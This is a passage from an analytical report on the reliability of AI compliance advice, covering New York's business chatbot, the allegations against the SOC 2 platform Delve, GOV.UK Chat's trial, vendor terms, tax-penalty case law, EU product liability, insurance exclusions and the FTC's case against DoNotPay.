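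This history weakens one argument for widely shared tools, that the operator can correct an error once for everybody. The press reported the errors and the mayor handed the article to the team, but five days after publication Offenhartz still found the chatbot giving false answers about dismissals and waste. Correcting a chatbot can be harder than correcting a web page because a language model can make the same mistake in many wordings, so fixing one reported answer may leave the others in place.

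None of these reports identifies a business that broke the law, or a worker or tenant who lost money, because of the chatbot. The wrong answers they describe went to reporters and to readers who were testing it. Few owners may have used the chatbot, or those who did may have checked its answers. Harm may also have gone unreported, because a waiter who loses part of the tips has no way of knowing that the idea came from a city website, and an owner who did know would have little reason to tell a newspaper. The people who found the errors were also unusual users, because they already knew the answers to their questions.

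### What a SOC 2 report is for

A young software company that wants to sell to a bank has to persuade it that the bank's data will be safe. The bank can't easily inspect every supplier, so it asks for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. An independent accounting firm examines the supplier's security measures, or controls, under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and gives an opinion on them. A control might be encrypting all laptops or deleting a customer's data when the customer leaves. A Type II report covers whether the controls worked over a period, often a few months.

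The report is useful only if the company and the auditor write separate parts. The company describes its own systems and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor must design the tests, run them and write the conclusions. Many buyers assume that even a sound report guarantees more than it does. Jeff Brown, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), describes it as an attestation about particular controls over a limited period, not a guarantee of security.

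Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* explains that SOC 2 is voluntary but can decide who wins a contract with a large company or a government. A startup therefore buys the report largely to show others. Delve also sells help with two binding laws, the US health privacy law HIPAA and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Delve, founded in 2023, offered to use AI agents to cut the tedious work of preparing for an audit from months to days. It raised money at a $300 million valuation in July 2025 and claimed more than 1,000 customers by January 2026.

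### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous writer whose employer had been a Delve customer published *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), a long attack on the company. DeepDelver alleged that the company supplied customers with made-up evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions and relied on audit firms that signed without real checks.

According to the account, Delve first quoted DeepDelver's firm $15,000 for SOC 2. By the end of the negotiation, Delve had cut the price to $6,000 and added a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack by security experts), provided the firm signed within 24 hours. The firm had no good way to tell whether $6,000 was a bargain or a sign that nobody would do the work. It was reassured by the well-known startups that Delve named as customers.

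The platform then allegedly presented forms already filled in, including minutes of board meetings that had never happened, a risk assessment with ten standard risks, and three ready-made security incidents for a required exercise. A public "trust page" listed the firm's security measures before the firm had done any of the work. DeepDelver alleges that Delve also marked background checks and training as complete for employees who had done neither.

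The strongest evidence came from a spreadsheet, accidentally left public by Delve, that linked to hundreds of customers' draft reports. DeepDelver and colleagues from other customer firms compared the text of 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II.

| Text in the drafts | How many contained it |
|---|---|
| The same awkward sentence about security software on devices | 493 of 494 |
| No security incident during the period, with the same word missing | 259 of 259 |
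| No significant change in people, roles or responsibilities | 259 of 259 |
| A conclusion about cyber incidents under the heading of insurance | 259 of 259 |

The first row proves little, because companies on the same platform will adopt similar controls and describe them in similar words, mistakes included. The third row is much harder to explain, because it covers what supposedly happened or didn't happen at each company. Suppose 99% of such firms really had no significant change in roles during the period. If the firms are independent, the chance that all 259 had none is about 7%. If the true share is 95%, which still seems high for startups, the chance is about one in 600,000. The conclusions in the drafts almost certainly came from a template rather than 259 separate examinations.

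But these were drafts, and a template might contain a default conclusion that the auditor replaces after testing, which would be poor practice but not fraud. DeepDelver disputes this reading, arguing that the conclusions appeared in drafts before customers had described their own systems, and alleges that auditors then signed reports with the template text unchanged. The charge of fraud depends on whether auditors signed unchanged text, so the signed reports and the auditors' working papers matter more than the number of matching drafts.

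### Delve's denial and what followed

Delve denies the allegations. It says that it has never issued an audit report, that independent auditors make the final decision, and that customers may bring their own auditor or choose one from its network. It also says the prewritten documents were templates like those common in the industry, which customers were responsible for reviewing and changing. The company compared itself to tax preparation software, according to a timeline from Infinity Compliance.

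In April, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, said in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the leak came from an attacker who had bought the product under false pretences and stolen internal data. Kaushik called the posts a mix of fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context, but also apologized to customers and conceded that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. Delve offered free repeat audits and penetration tests, removed some audit firms from its network, and halted any automation that touched the audit process.

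Either a guilty company or an innocent one trying to calm its customers might take those measures. The halt does imply that audits had involved some automation, but not that the automation wrote the conclusions. Whether the source was a whistleblower or a thief doesn't affect the accuracy of the reports, but it does affect how far to trust the parts of the story that rest on DeepDelver's word alone, such as what happened on sales calls.

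Wispr Flow, a Delve customer that makes dictation software, looked into its own records and found gaps between its policies and its practices, then hired another compliance company, Sherry reports. The finding carries some weight because it comes from a named customer, but such gaps also occur at firms whose auditors are honest. Another customer, Bland, hired an independent auditor to check its controls. The startup accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). One of Delve's founders described the removal as parting ways.

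The trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights stresses that the allegations remain unproven. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* links Delve to a data breach at Mercor that several law firms have taken an interest in. That blog advertises one of Delve's competitors. A breach at a customer also wouldn't show that its certification was false, since attackers break into companies with sound reports too.

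The accounting profession has responded more broadly. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the AICPA has issued guidance for peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work. According to a summary by the compliance company CertPro, the guidance encourages reviewers to look at several SOC 2 engagements when a firm performs many, and to examine how the firm uses templates and automated platforms. This addresses the right weakness, since comparing many reports exposes repetition that a customer can't see in a single report, which may look careful and specific.

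### What Delve's customers could judge

If the allegations are true, Delve's customers couldn't judge whether the audit was real, and most had bought the service because they lacked that expertise. But they could judge simpler matters, such as whether a board meeting had taken place. By DeepDelver's own account, the firm knew that its policies described measures it didn't have, and adopted them anyway because nobody had time to rewrite them. When it asked whether this would pass an audit, Delve replied that no customer had ever failed one.

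The experiments on detection assume that someone who notices a wrong answer will want to avoid it, but that is not always true. A startup that needs a certificate to close a sale has a reason to accept a document it knows is inaccurate, particularly if a specialist says that everyone does. The startup's own customers, who receive the report next, know even less. DeepDelver recalls that some large buyers never opened the report, while others asked for proof of the penetration test, which had never taken place. By the same account, the firm lost several deals while it tried to do the missing work. The coverage of New York's chatbot contains no comparable report of a loss, though this one comes from an anonymous and hostile source.

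Without Delve, the startup might have paid more for a slower audit, or gone without a certificate and lost the contract. A false certificate would be worse for its customers than either outcome. They would share data with a supplier they might otherwise have turned down, and people whose medical records that supplier handles would bear part of the risk without knowing about the certificate. The startup would gain sales, at least for a while. If this happened, the service shifted risk to others without lowering it.

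DeepDelver complained that the product contained almost no AI and that the promised automation amounted to forms and screenshots. Kaushik disputes this and points to more than 600 automated tests. The case is poor evidence about how often language models err, but it does suggest that "AI-native" can be another quality buyers can't check.

Two details do concern AI directly. The first is a tool that fills in the security questionnaires that large buyers send to suppliers. It answered about 70% of the questions for DeepDelver's firm, using the firm's policies. Because the policies were false, many of the answers were too, including a claim of a 200-hour penetration test. The tool seems to have read its sources correctly, whereas New York's chatbot may well have given wrong answers even though the official pages were right. Better retrieval would help with New York's problem, but it would not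 correct false policies.

Delve's platform also included a chatbot. DeepDelver writes that more than half the time, it replied that the evidence in the platform wasn't sufficient. If that is accurate, the customer carried on despite repeated, correct warnings from the AI.

### GOV.UK Chat and testing before release

The British government moved more slowly than New York. Its Government Digital Service, which runs the official website GOV.UK, built a chatbot that answers from the site's pages and first gave it to a limited group of users. In January 2024, the service reported that nearly 70% of them found the answers useful. But it had also seen a few invented answers, and it concluded that the chatbot was not yet accurate enough for a government site, where people expect the facts to be right.

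The decision to hold back was based on a separate check of the answers. The users' ratings alone, which probably reflect clarity more than correctness, could have made the pilot look like a success.

Some users in the pilot also dismissed the risk of error because the chatbot carried the GOV.UK name, a problem that accuracy scores don't measure. Jevin West, a professor at the University of Washington, had the same worry about New York's chatbot, telling Offenhartz that people give government a different level of trust. If a city or ministry puts its name on a compliance assistant, users may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors, even if its answers are no worse than a commercial chatbot's. The assistant can make up for this only by giving correct answers more often.

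In November 2024, the Government Digital Service moved on to a trial with up to 15,000 business users, who could ask about topics such as setting up a company. New York also called its chatbot a pilot, but put it on a public website for anyone to use. Who can act on the answers during testing matters more than whether the service is called a pilot. This comparison doesn't show that the British chatbot was more accurate, because nobody gave the two chatbots comparable questions.

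### From published errors to an error rate

Case reports are useful for showing how a failure happens. The published example of the New York chatbot's answer on tips shows which neighbouring rule probably caused the error, why a payroll check would miss it and who would bear the loss, whereas a test score would have counted it as one error among many. The Delve allegations, if they hold up, show how a false document can get past a customer, an auditor and a buyer when each has a reason not to look closely.

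These case reports are nearly useless for estimating how often failures happen. A chatbot that answers 100,000 questions a year would give 2,000 wrong answers at an error rate of 2% and 40,000 at 40%, and either could produce the same damning article. Reporters also choose questions on which they expect errors, and they print the failures. New York's chatbot failed on matters as basic as the minimum wage, which suggests a high error rate, since a tool that is right 98% of the time should seldom miss such questions, but doesn't show what the rate is.

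Reporters also don't cover a service that gives 50,000 business owners correct answers about permits, or one whose errors are too subtle for them to spot. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so a chatbot built today on the same official pages would probably avoid most of the published mistakes.

A city that keeps its chatbot's logs could estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points by drawing 400 answers at random and having the agencies that enforce the rules check them. At ten minutes an answer, this would take one person less than two working weeks, a small expense compared with the half a million dollars that New York's mayor said the chatbot had cost.

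## Who pays when the advice is wrong

Suppose a ten-person design firm in the United States wants to treat a designer as an independent contractor. The designer works set hours at the firm's office, under its manager and on its computers. The owner describes the arrangement to a chatbot on a $20-a-month plan, and it replies that a signed contractor agreement settles the matter. The reply is wrong because under American law the actual working relationship matters more than what the contract calls it. Two years later the designer complains to a labour agency, and the firm has to pay $40,000: $30,000 for overtime and payroll taxes, $6,000 for penalties and $4,000 for legal fees.

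The figures are invented, but they illustrate who bears the cost. The firm should have been paying the $30,000 all along, so the bad advice cost it only the other $10,000. Until the complaint, the designer and the tax authorities were short of that $30,000. If the designer had never complained, the two of them would have borne the whole cost of the wrong answer, and the firm would have come out ahead.

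An accountant who gave the same answer would have owed the firm a duty of care, a legal obligation to advise with reasonable skill. The firm could try to recover the $10,000 from the accountant, who usually has insurance for such claims, but it would have to prove that the answer was negligent as well as wrong. It generally couldn't recover the $30,000, because it would have owed the same wages and taxes if the advice had been correct.

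| Part of the bill | Wrong answer from an accountant | Wrong answer from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Overtime and payroll taxes, $30,000 | Firm pays | Firm pays |
| Penalties, $6,000 | Tax authority may excuse them; if not, firm may claim from the accountant | Firm probably pays |
| Legal fees, $4,000 | Firm may claim from the accountant | Firm pays |
| Most the firm could recover from whoever gave the answer | About $10,000 | $240 |

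Having someone to sue therefore helps recover at most a quarter of this bill. It is worth more when the advice causes the entire loss, such as when an adviser wrongly tells a café that it needs no licence and the café is fined.

### What the vendors' terms provide

The $240 comes from OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual ChatGPT plans outside Europe. Users agree not to rely on the output "as a substitute for professional advice" and to check its accuracy themselves. OpenAI accepts no liability for indirect losses such as lost profits, and caps its total liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months. The firm would still need a valid claim to get anything.

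Two other clauses create risks for employers. The first bars users from relying on output about a person when making decisions with legal or other serious consequences for that person, including employment decisions. An owner who asks about a particular designer and acts on the answer has arguably broken the contract. The second requires a business to indemnify OpenAI, which means covering OpenAI's costs if someone else makes a claim arising from the business's use of the service. If the designer somehow sued OpenAI over the answer, OpenAI could make the firm pay those costs.

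These terms apply only as far as the law allows, and a court might refuse to enforce some of them, but few firms would go to court over $240. Users also give up class actions, and unless they opt out within 30 days, most disputes go to arbitration. If 1,200 firms on the same plan received the same wrong answer and each lost $10,000, they would lose $12 million in total and could recover at most $288,000. The contract gives the vendor little financial reason to prevent such errors, though the risk of bad publicity and lost customers may provide one.

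Companies that sell to lawyers use similar terms. Brightflag, which makes software for corporate legal departments, provides its AI features "as is" and has customers acknowledge that the output isn't legal, tax or other professional advice. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen says OpenAI aims to shift as much responsibility to the user as it can. OpenAI told the publication that it hadn't changed how the model behaves, so the chatbot still answers the kinds of questions that its users have agreed not to rely on it for.

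Peninsula, a British company that advises small employers on staff and safety matters, comes closest to offering a guarantee. Its *Introducing BRAINBOX+* advertises an AI tool with "reliable answers that keep your business protected", and elsewhere the company promises "legally correct answers". Neither statement means the company will pay for a wrong answer. But according to its *Our Insurance Service*, customers can buy a policy that covers legal fees and certain tribunal awards, up to £200,000 a claim, if they have taken and followed the advice of the company's advisory service.

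The insurer, Irwell Insurance Company, called this cover "Advice-Dependent" in a 2020 policy summary. The condition is almost the reverse of OpenAI's, since customers are covered only if they relied on the advice. An owner would need to ask in writing whether the AI tool's answers count as advice from the advisory service. Back taxes for a misclassified worker may also fall outside the cover, because the awards Peninsula mentions are for unfair dismissal and indirect discrimination.

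Few vendors could afford to guarantee every answer at chatbot prices. In the earlier worked example, the assistant left 12 undetected errors per 100 questions. If each error cost the customer £2,000 on average and the vendor paid for all of them, the guarantee would cost £240 a question, more than the £150 assumed for a human adviser. With the improved assistant, which left 4.75 errors, it would cost £95, or £9.50 if only one error in ten was ever discovered. A guarantee therefore becomes more affordable as the tool improves, but also if most errors stay hidden.

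### When reliance on advice excuses a penalty

A taxpayer who follows bad advice still owes the tax, but American law excuses many penalties if the taxpayer had "reasonable cause". Reliance on a professional is the classic example. Federal Tax Procedure (2026), a lawyer's blog, reports that in early 2026 the US Tax Court excused a family that had relied on a large specialist firm for advice on research tax credits.

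The Tax Court's usual test requires that the adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify the reliance, that the taxpayer supplied the necessary and accurate information, and that the taxpayer actually relied on the advice in good faith. A chatbot is hard to fit within the first requirement, particularly if the taxpayer has accepted terms saying its output is no substitute for professional advice. Many users would fail the second, since people without legal training often leave out decisive facts, and chatbots often don't ask for them as an accountant could.

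Courts haven't ruled out reliance on software, however. In *Huang v. United States* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered the case of a woman whose parents abroad had given her money towards a house. The advice she got from TurboTax, a tax program, was that "no matter how much or how little, you don't report anything". That is normally right for someone who receives a gift, but large gifts from abroad require a special form. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) charged her penalties of more than $91,000 for filing the forms late, then reduced them to about $36,500 after an appeal.

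Huang paid and sued for a refund. The government asked the judge to throw out her case, partly because the same court had rejected a TurboTax defence in 2018. The judge refused, noting that the court had examined the evidence before making the earlier ruling. The judge also noted that the Tax Court had accepted in 2011 that good-faith reliance on tax software can support a reasonable-cause defence. Huang's inexperience, the obscurity of the rule and her prompt correction also counted in her favour. The ruling let her claim proceed but didn't establish that she was right. Thomson Reuters' *Foreign Gift Penalty Suit Partially Survives IRS Attempt to Dismiss* reports that in May 2026 the same court let a TurboTax user who had received $287,108 in wedding gifts proceed with a similar claim.

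A business is likely to face a stricter standard. Journal of Accountancy's *LLC lacks reasonable cause for information-reporting failures* describes a car auction company that blamed its compliance software for its failure to report cash payments of more than $10,000. The Tax Court upheld the penalties because the company couldn't prove that the software had malfunctioned or that its own controls for spotting missed reports were adequate. But the court rejected the IRS's claim that a software malfunction can never be an excuse, according to Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025). The ruling suggests that a firm has to show how it checked its software, which is hardest for a firm with nobody qualified to check it.

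It is even less certain whether relying on generative AI would excuse a taxpayer from penalties. The tax lawyer Wood (2026), in *IRS Waives Penalties For Reasonable Cause*, writes that the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, considers reliance on AI advice unlikely to be reasonable unless a tax professional has vetted it. But the page Wood links to, Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024, updated January 2026), doesn't discuss penalties. It warns people not to rely solely on such advice and reminds them that they are responsible for their returns. Wood's prediction is a plausible reading of the three-part test, but it isn't an official position, and none of these cases involved a chatbot or a misclassified worker.

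British rules also depend on how careful the taxpayer was. In *Hill v HMRC* (2026), the Upper Tribunal applied a rule that relying on another person is no excuse unless the taxpayer took reasonable care. Solicitors Journal's *David Hill v HMRC* reports that the two taxpayers had ignored repeated warnings from the tax authority, HMRC, and hadn't asked questions when their adviser's position changed. Simmons & Simmons' *Tax penalties for “carelessness” and “deliberate inaccuracy”* describes a case in which a tribunal cancelled a penalty for carelessness because the company had taken a reasonable though mistaken view of the law, supported by professional advice and case law.

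Small firms don't always need to pay for advice to be careful, though. Tax Journal's *Krason careless conduct* reports that the tribunal in *Krason v HMRC* (2026) rejected HMRC's argument that a reasonable person would have obtained written advice for protection.

In the best-known British tax cases about AI, taxpayers used it at a later stage, to argue their appeals. Cattell's *AI at the tax tribunal* describes a taxpayer who appealed against a penalty in 2023 by citing nine fictitious tribunal decisions. In another appeal, over £12,918 in coronavirus support payments, AI produced three fictitious decisions. The judge said nobody should rely on AI's accuracy without checking, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI chatbot invented legal cases in taxpayer's failed appeal against HMRC*. A tribunal might well take the same view of a business owner who relied on a chatbot before filing a return,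 but these cases didn't decide that.

### Official tools that don't bind the agency

*Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky, 2023) shows why a firm may get no protection even when the wrong answer comes from the government. The paper studies the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, an online questionnaire that uses no language model and had over five million visits in 2020. The user picks a topic, answers fixed questions and receives a result headed "Answers".

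In one example, a car salesperson asks whether the cost of a business degree is tax-deductible. The tool asks whether the degree is a minimum requirement of the job, and the salesperson truthfully answers no. After a few more questions, the tool replies that the cost is deductible. Courts have decided such cases both ways, depending on facts that the tool never asks about.

If the IRS later challenges the deduction, it can disregard its tool's answer. Courts have held that informal guidance can't change the law, and the IRS considers itself bound only by statements in its official bulletin, which doesn't include the tool's answers. The salesperson would also have trouble avoiding a penalty for negligence. One defence requires a "reasonable basis" for the deduction, but the regulations don't list the IRS's website or tools among the authorities that can supply one. The salesperson could still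 plead reasonable cause, which Wood explains depends more on the taxpayer's conduct than on legal authorities. Blank and Osofsky found that no federal agency published an archive of changes to its tools' questions and answers, so a screenshot would help, as it did in Huang's case.

There is a good reason not to make the agency honour every answer its tool gives. Two people in the same position could then owe different amounts of tax because only one of them had used the tool. Blank and Osofsky therefore proposed a narrower rule, under which agencies would at least spare people penalties when they reasonably rely on automated guidance, without changing the tax they owe. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, adopted 20 of the pair's recommendations but not this one, according to UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help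 Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* (2025). The disclaimers on New York City's chatbot likewise left the risk with the business owner.

### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, appears to help users of AI. It expressly includes software and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability towards an injured person by contract, so a disclaimer like OpenAI's would have no effect on such a claim.

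But the directive wouldn't help a European version of the design firm. Only natural persons can claim, which excludes companies and charities. The damage must also be death, personal injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, or the loss of data that isn't used professionally. This rules out back pay, fines and legal fees. Under the recitals, which explain the rules, pure economic loss shouldn't trigger liability by itself. An owner who trades without forming a company is a natural person, but their claim would still fail because of the type of loss. So would a claim by the designer, who has lost wages but wasn't injured. National contract and negligence law still apply, including any limits they place on disclaimers.

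The directive could matter when wrong compliance advice leads to physical harm. Suppose a bakery asks an assistant which safety guard the law requires on a dough mixer, follows a wrong answer, and an employee is injured. As a natural person with a personal injury, the employee could claim compensation, including for lost income. The bakery's mistake wouldn't reduce what the vendor owed.

The employee would still have to show that the assistant was defective, and the vendor could point to a recital under which information is not a product. The recital's examples of information are media files, e-books and source code, but the same recital treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. Courts will probably have to decide whether a generated answer is information or part of how a product works.

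### What insurance leaves out

Many small firms have commercial general liability insurance, which mainly covers injury to other people and damage to their property. In January 2026, the organization that writes standard policy forms for American insurers introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. It wrote them because insurers asked for a way to deal with the new risk, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The law firm Fenwick explains that one exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising out of the technology. MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* warns that an insurer can add an exclusion at renewal and the owner may not notice.

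The exclusion makes little difference to the design firm, because a general liability policy doesn't normally cover a firm's wages, taxes or penalties anyway. It could matter much more to an American bakery in the same position as the European one, if the accident injured a customer. The policy would normally cover that claim, but the insurer could now argue that the injury arose out of generative AI because a chatbot had given the wrong safety rule. The policy's wording and the courts will determine how close the connection must be.

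Other policies may still pay. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) points to cyber insurance, directors' and officers' insurance, and errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional work. It can be hard to tell which policy applies. In *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, the insurer Chubb expects many AI incidents to appear as familiar claims such as negligent advice. In another leaflet, Chubb warns that many organizations unknowingly carry "silent AI risk" because their policies have gaps or ambiguous wording.

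A human adviser may also offer a client less protection if the adviser's professional insurance excludes AI. Agent Liability EU's *AI Policy Exclusions* (2026), an online guide, reports that the insurer W.R. Berkley has a form that extends an AI exclusion to errors-and-omissions and directors' policies. The guide isn't a strong source, and such exclusions may be rare. But if an accountant with this exclusion uses AI to answer the question about the designer and gets it wrong, the firm can sue, but the accountant might not be able to pay. A client who chooses a professional for the insurance should ask whether it covers work done with AI.

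### Chats as evidence

The designer's lawyer will want to know what the owner thought when the firm made its decision. Attorney-client privilege would normally have kept a conversation with a lawyer private, but it may not protect the owner's chat with an AI tool.

In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation, applied to a criminal defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. According to HSF Kramer's *New York Court Finds That Client Chats With Claude Are Not Privileged* (2026), FBI agents searching the defendant's home had seized about 31 documents that recorded these exchanges and that he had created after receiving a grand jury subpoena.

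Rakoff left open the possibility of protection for chats that a lawyer directs, suggesting that Claude might then arguably function like a professional who assists the lawyer, as Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* explains. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan held that AI material a litigant without a lawyer had prepared for the case did count as work product, according to Steptoe's *Public AI Use Not Privileged*.

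Neither exception is likely to help with an ordinary compliance question. The owner of the design firm had no lawyer and wasn't preparing for litigation, because there was no dispute yet. If the case reaches court, the designer could ask for the chat. The chat might help the firm by showing that the owner described the job honestly and received a clear answer, but it would hurt if the chatbot had warned that the designer was probably an employee and the owner had kept rephrasing the question until the answer changed. A firm that asks a chatbot about its duties creates a record of what it knew, and firms without a lawyer are the least likely to realize this.

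### The case against DoNotPay

Regulators can act against a vendor even when its customers can't sue. In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a complaint against DoNotPay, which had promoted its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to an early copy of the FTC complaint, general membership at times cost $36 every two months, and from 2021 the company offered a "Small Business Protection Plan".

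One of DoNotPay's claims directly concerned compliance. The company advertised that it could check a small business's website for violations of federal and state law using only the customer's email address, according to the FTC's letter *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*. It also warned that unaddressed violations could cost a business $125,000 in legal fees (SiliconANGLE, 2024). The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed as well as a human lawyer, and that it had hired no attorneys to check the quality of its legal features.

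An owner would have found it very hard to notice a false all-clear from such a check, because a clean report looks the same whether the website is lawful or the service failed to find the problems.

DoNotPay settled with the FTC, agreeing to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The payment is about what 890 customers would have paid for a year's general membership at $36 every two months. The FTC order also bars the company from misrepresenting the service's ability to check a website or document for legal violations, and from falsely claiming that it saves customers legal fees.

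The order should make vendors more careful about what they advertise, which helps under-resourced firms because they can't test the product themselves. But the case was about misleading advertising, so a vendor that gives the same wrong answers but promises little and disclaims the rest would be much harder to pursue on this basis. The FTC also didn't have to find out which businesses had broken the law because of a faulty check, and the settlement was far too small to cover many such losses.

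### Firms that never had an adviser

The owner of the design firm might reply that the vendor's disclaimer takes no protection away from the firm, because without the chatbot it would have guessed and had nobody to sue if the guess was wrong. This is largely right for firms that would otherwise have guessed, which earlier surveys suggest are the majority.

Asking an AI assistant may put such a firm in a slightly better position than guessing. In Huang's case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the most important factor in reasonable cause is generally how much effort the taxpayer made to report correctly, and that ignorance of the law isn't enough by itself. An owner who described the job fully, got a clear answer and kept a copy can show some effort, unlike one who never looked into the matter.

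The reply doesn't work for a firm that would otherwise have paid an accountant. By using a chatbot instead, the firm saves the fee but gives up a possible claim against the adviser, a stronger defence against penalties and, if the adviser would have been a lawyer, legal privilege. The reply also doesn't settle matters for the designer, who can claim from the firm in either case but gets paid only if the firm has the money. If an accountant's insurer reimburses the firm for $10,000, the firm is more likely to survive and pay the overtime. Professional insurance indirectly protects people who never met the adviser, and the liability cap in a chatbot's terms leaves them more exposed.

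Some AI services restore this protection by making lawyers responsible for the product. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) has authorized Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. The firm handles debts of up to £10,000, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, and New Law Journal reports that it charges £2 for a letter.

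Under the SRA's rules, named solicitors at Garfield are responsible for everything its system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry a minimum level of insurance. A client who loses money through Garfield's negligence can therefore complain to a regulator and claim against an insured firm, for a service that costs little more than a chatbot. The client also approves every step, and the system can't propose case law, which removes the best-known source of fabrication.

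However, Garfield doesn't handle the kind of question the design firm asked. It acts only for claimants and doesn't advise on the merits of a case, according to The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*. A creditor usually knows the invoice is unpaid and needs help with the procedure. A compliance service would have to decide whether a rule applies, often from incomplete facts, and its insurer would price that risk. The SRA has since authorized another AI-enabled firm, LawFairy, and Utah and Arizona have opened their markets to new kinds of legal provider, as the International Bar Association's *Future of law* reports. So someone may well try to offer such a compliance service.

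Human review needn't make such a service expensive. A solicitor charging £200 an hour who spent five minutes on each answer would add about £17 to the price of that answer, compared with the £150 assumed for a full consultation. The client would then have someone to claim against. But five minutes is only slightly more time than court attorneys in Los Angeles have for each default judgment, and they let serious defects through.
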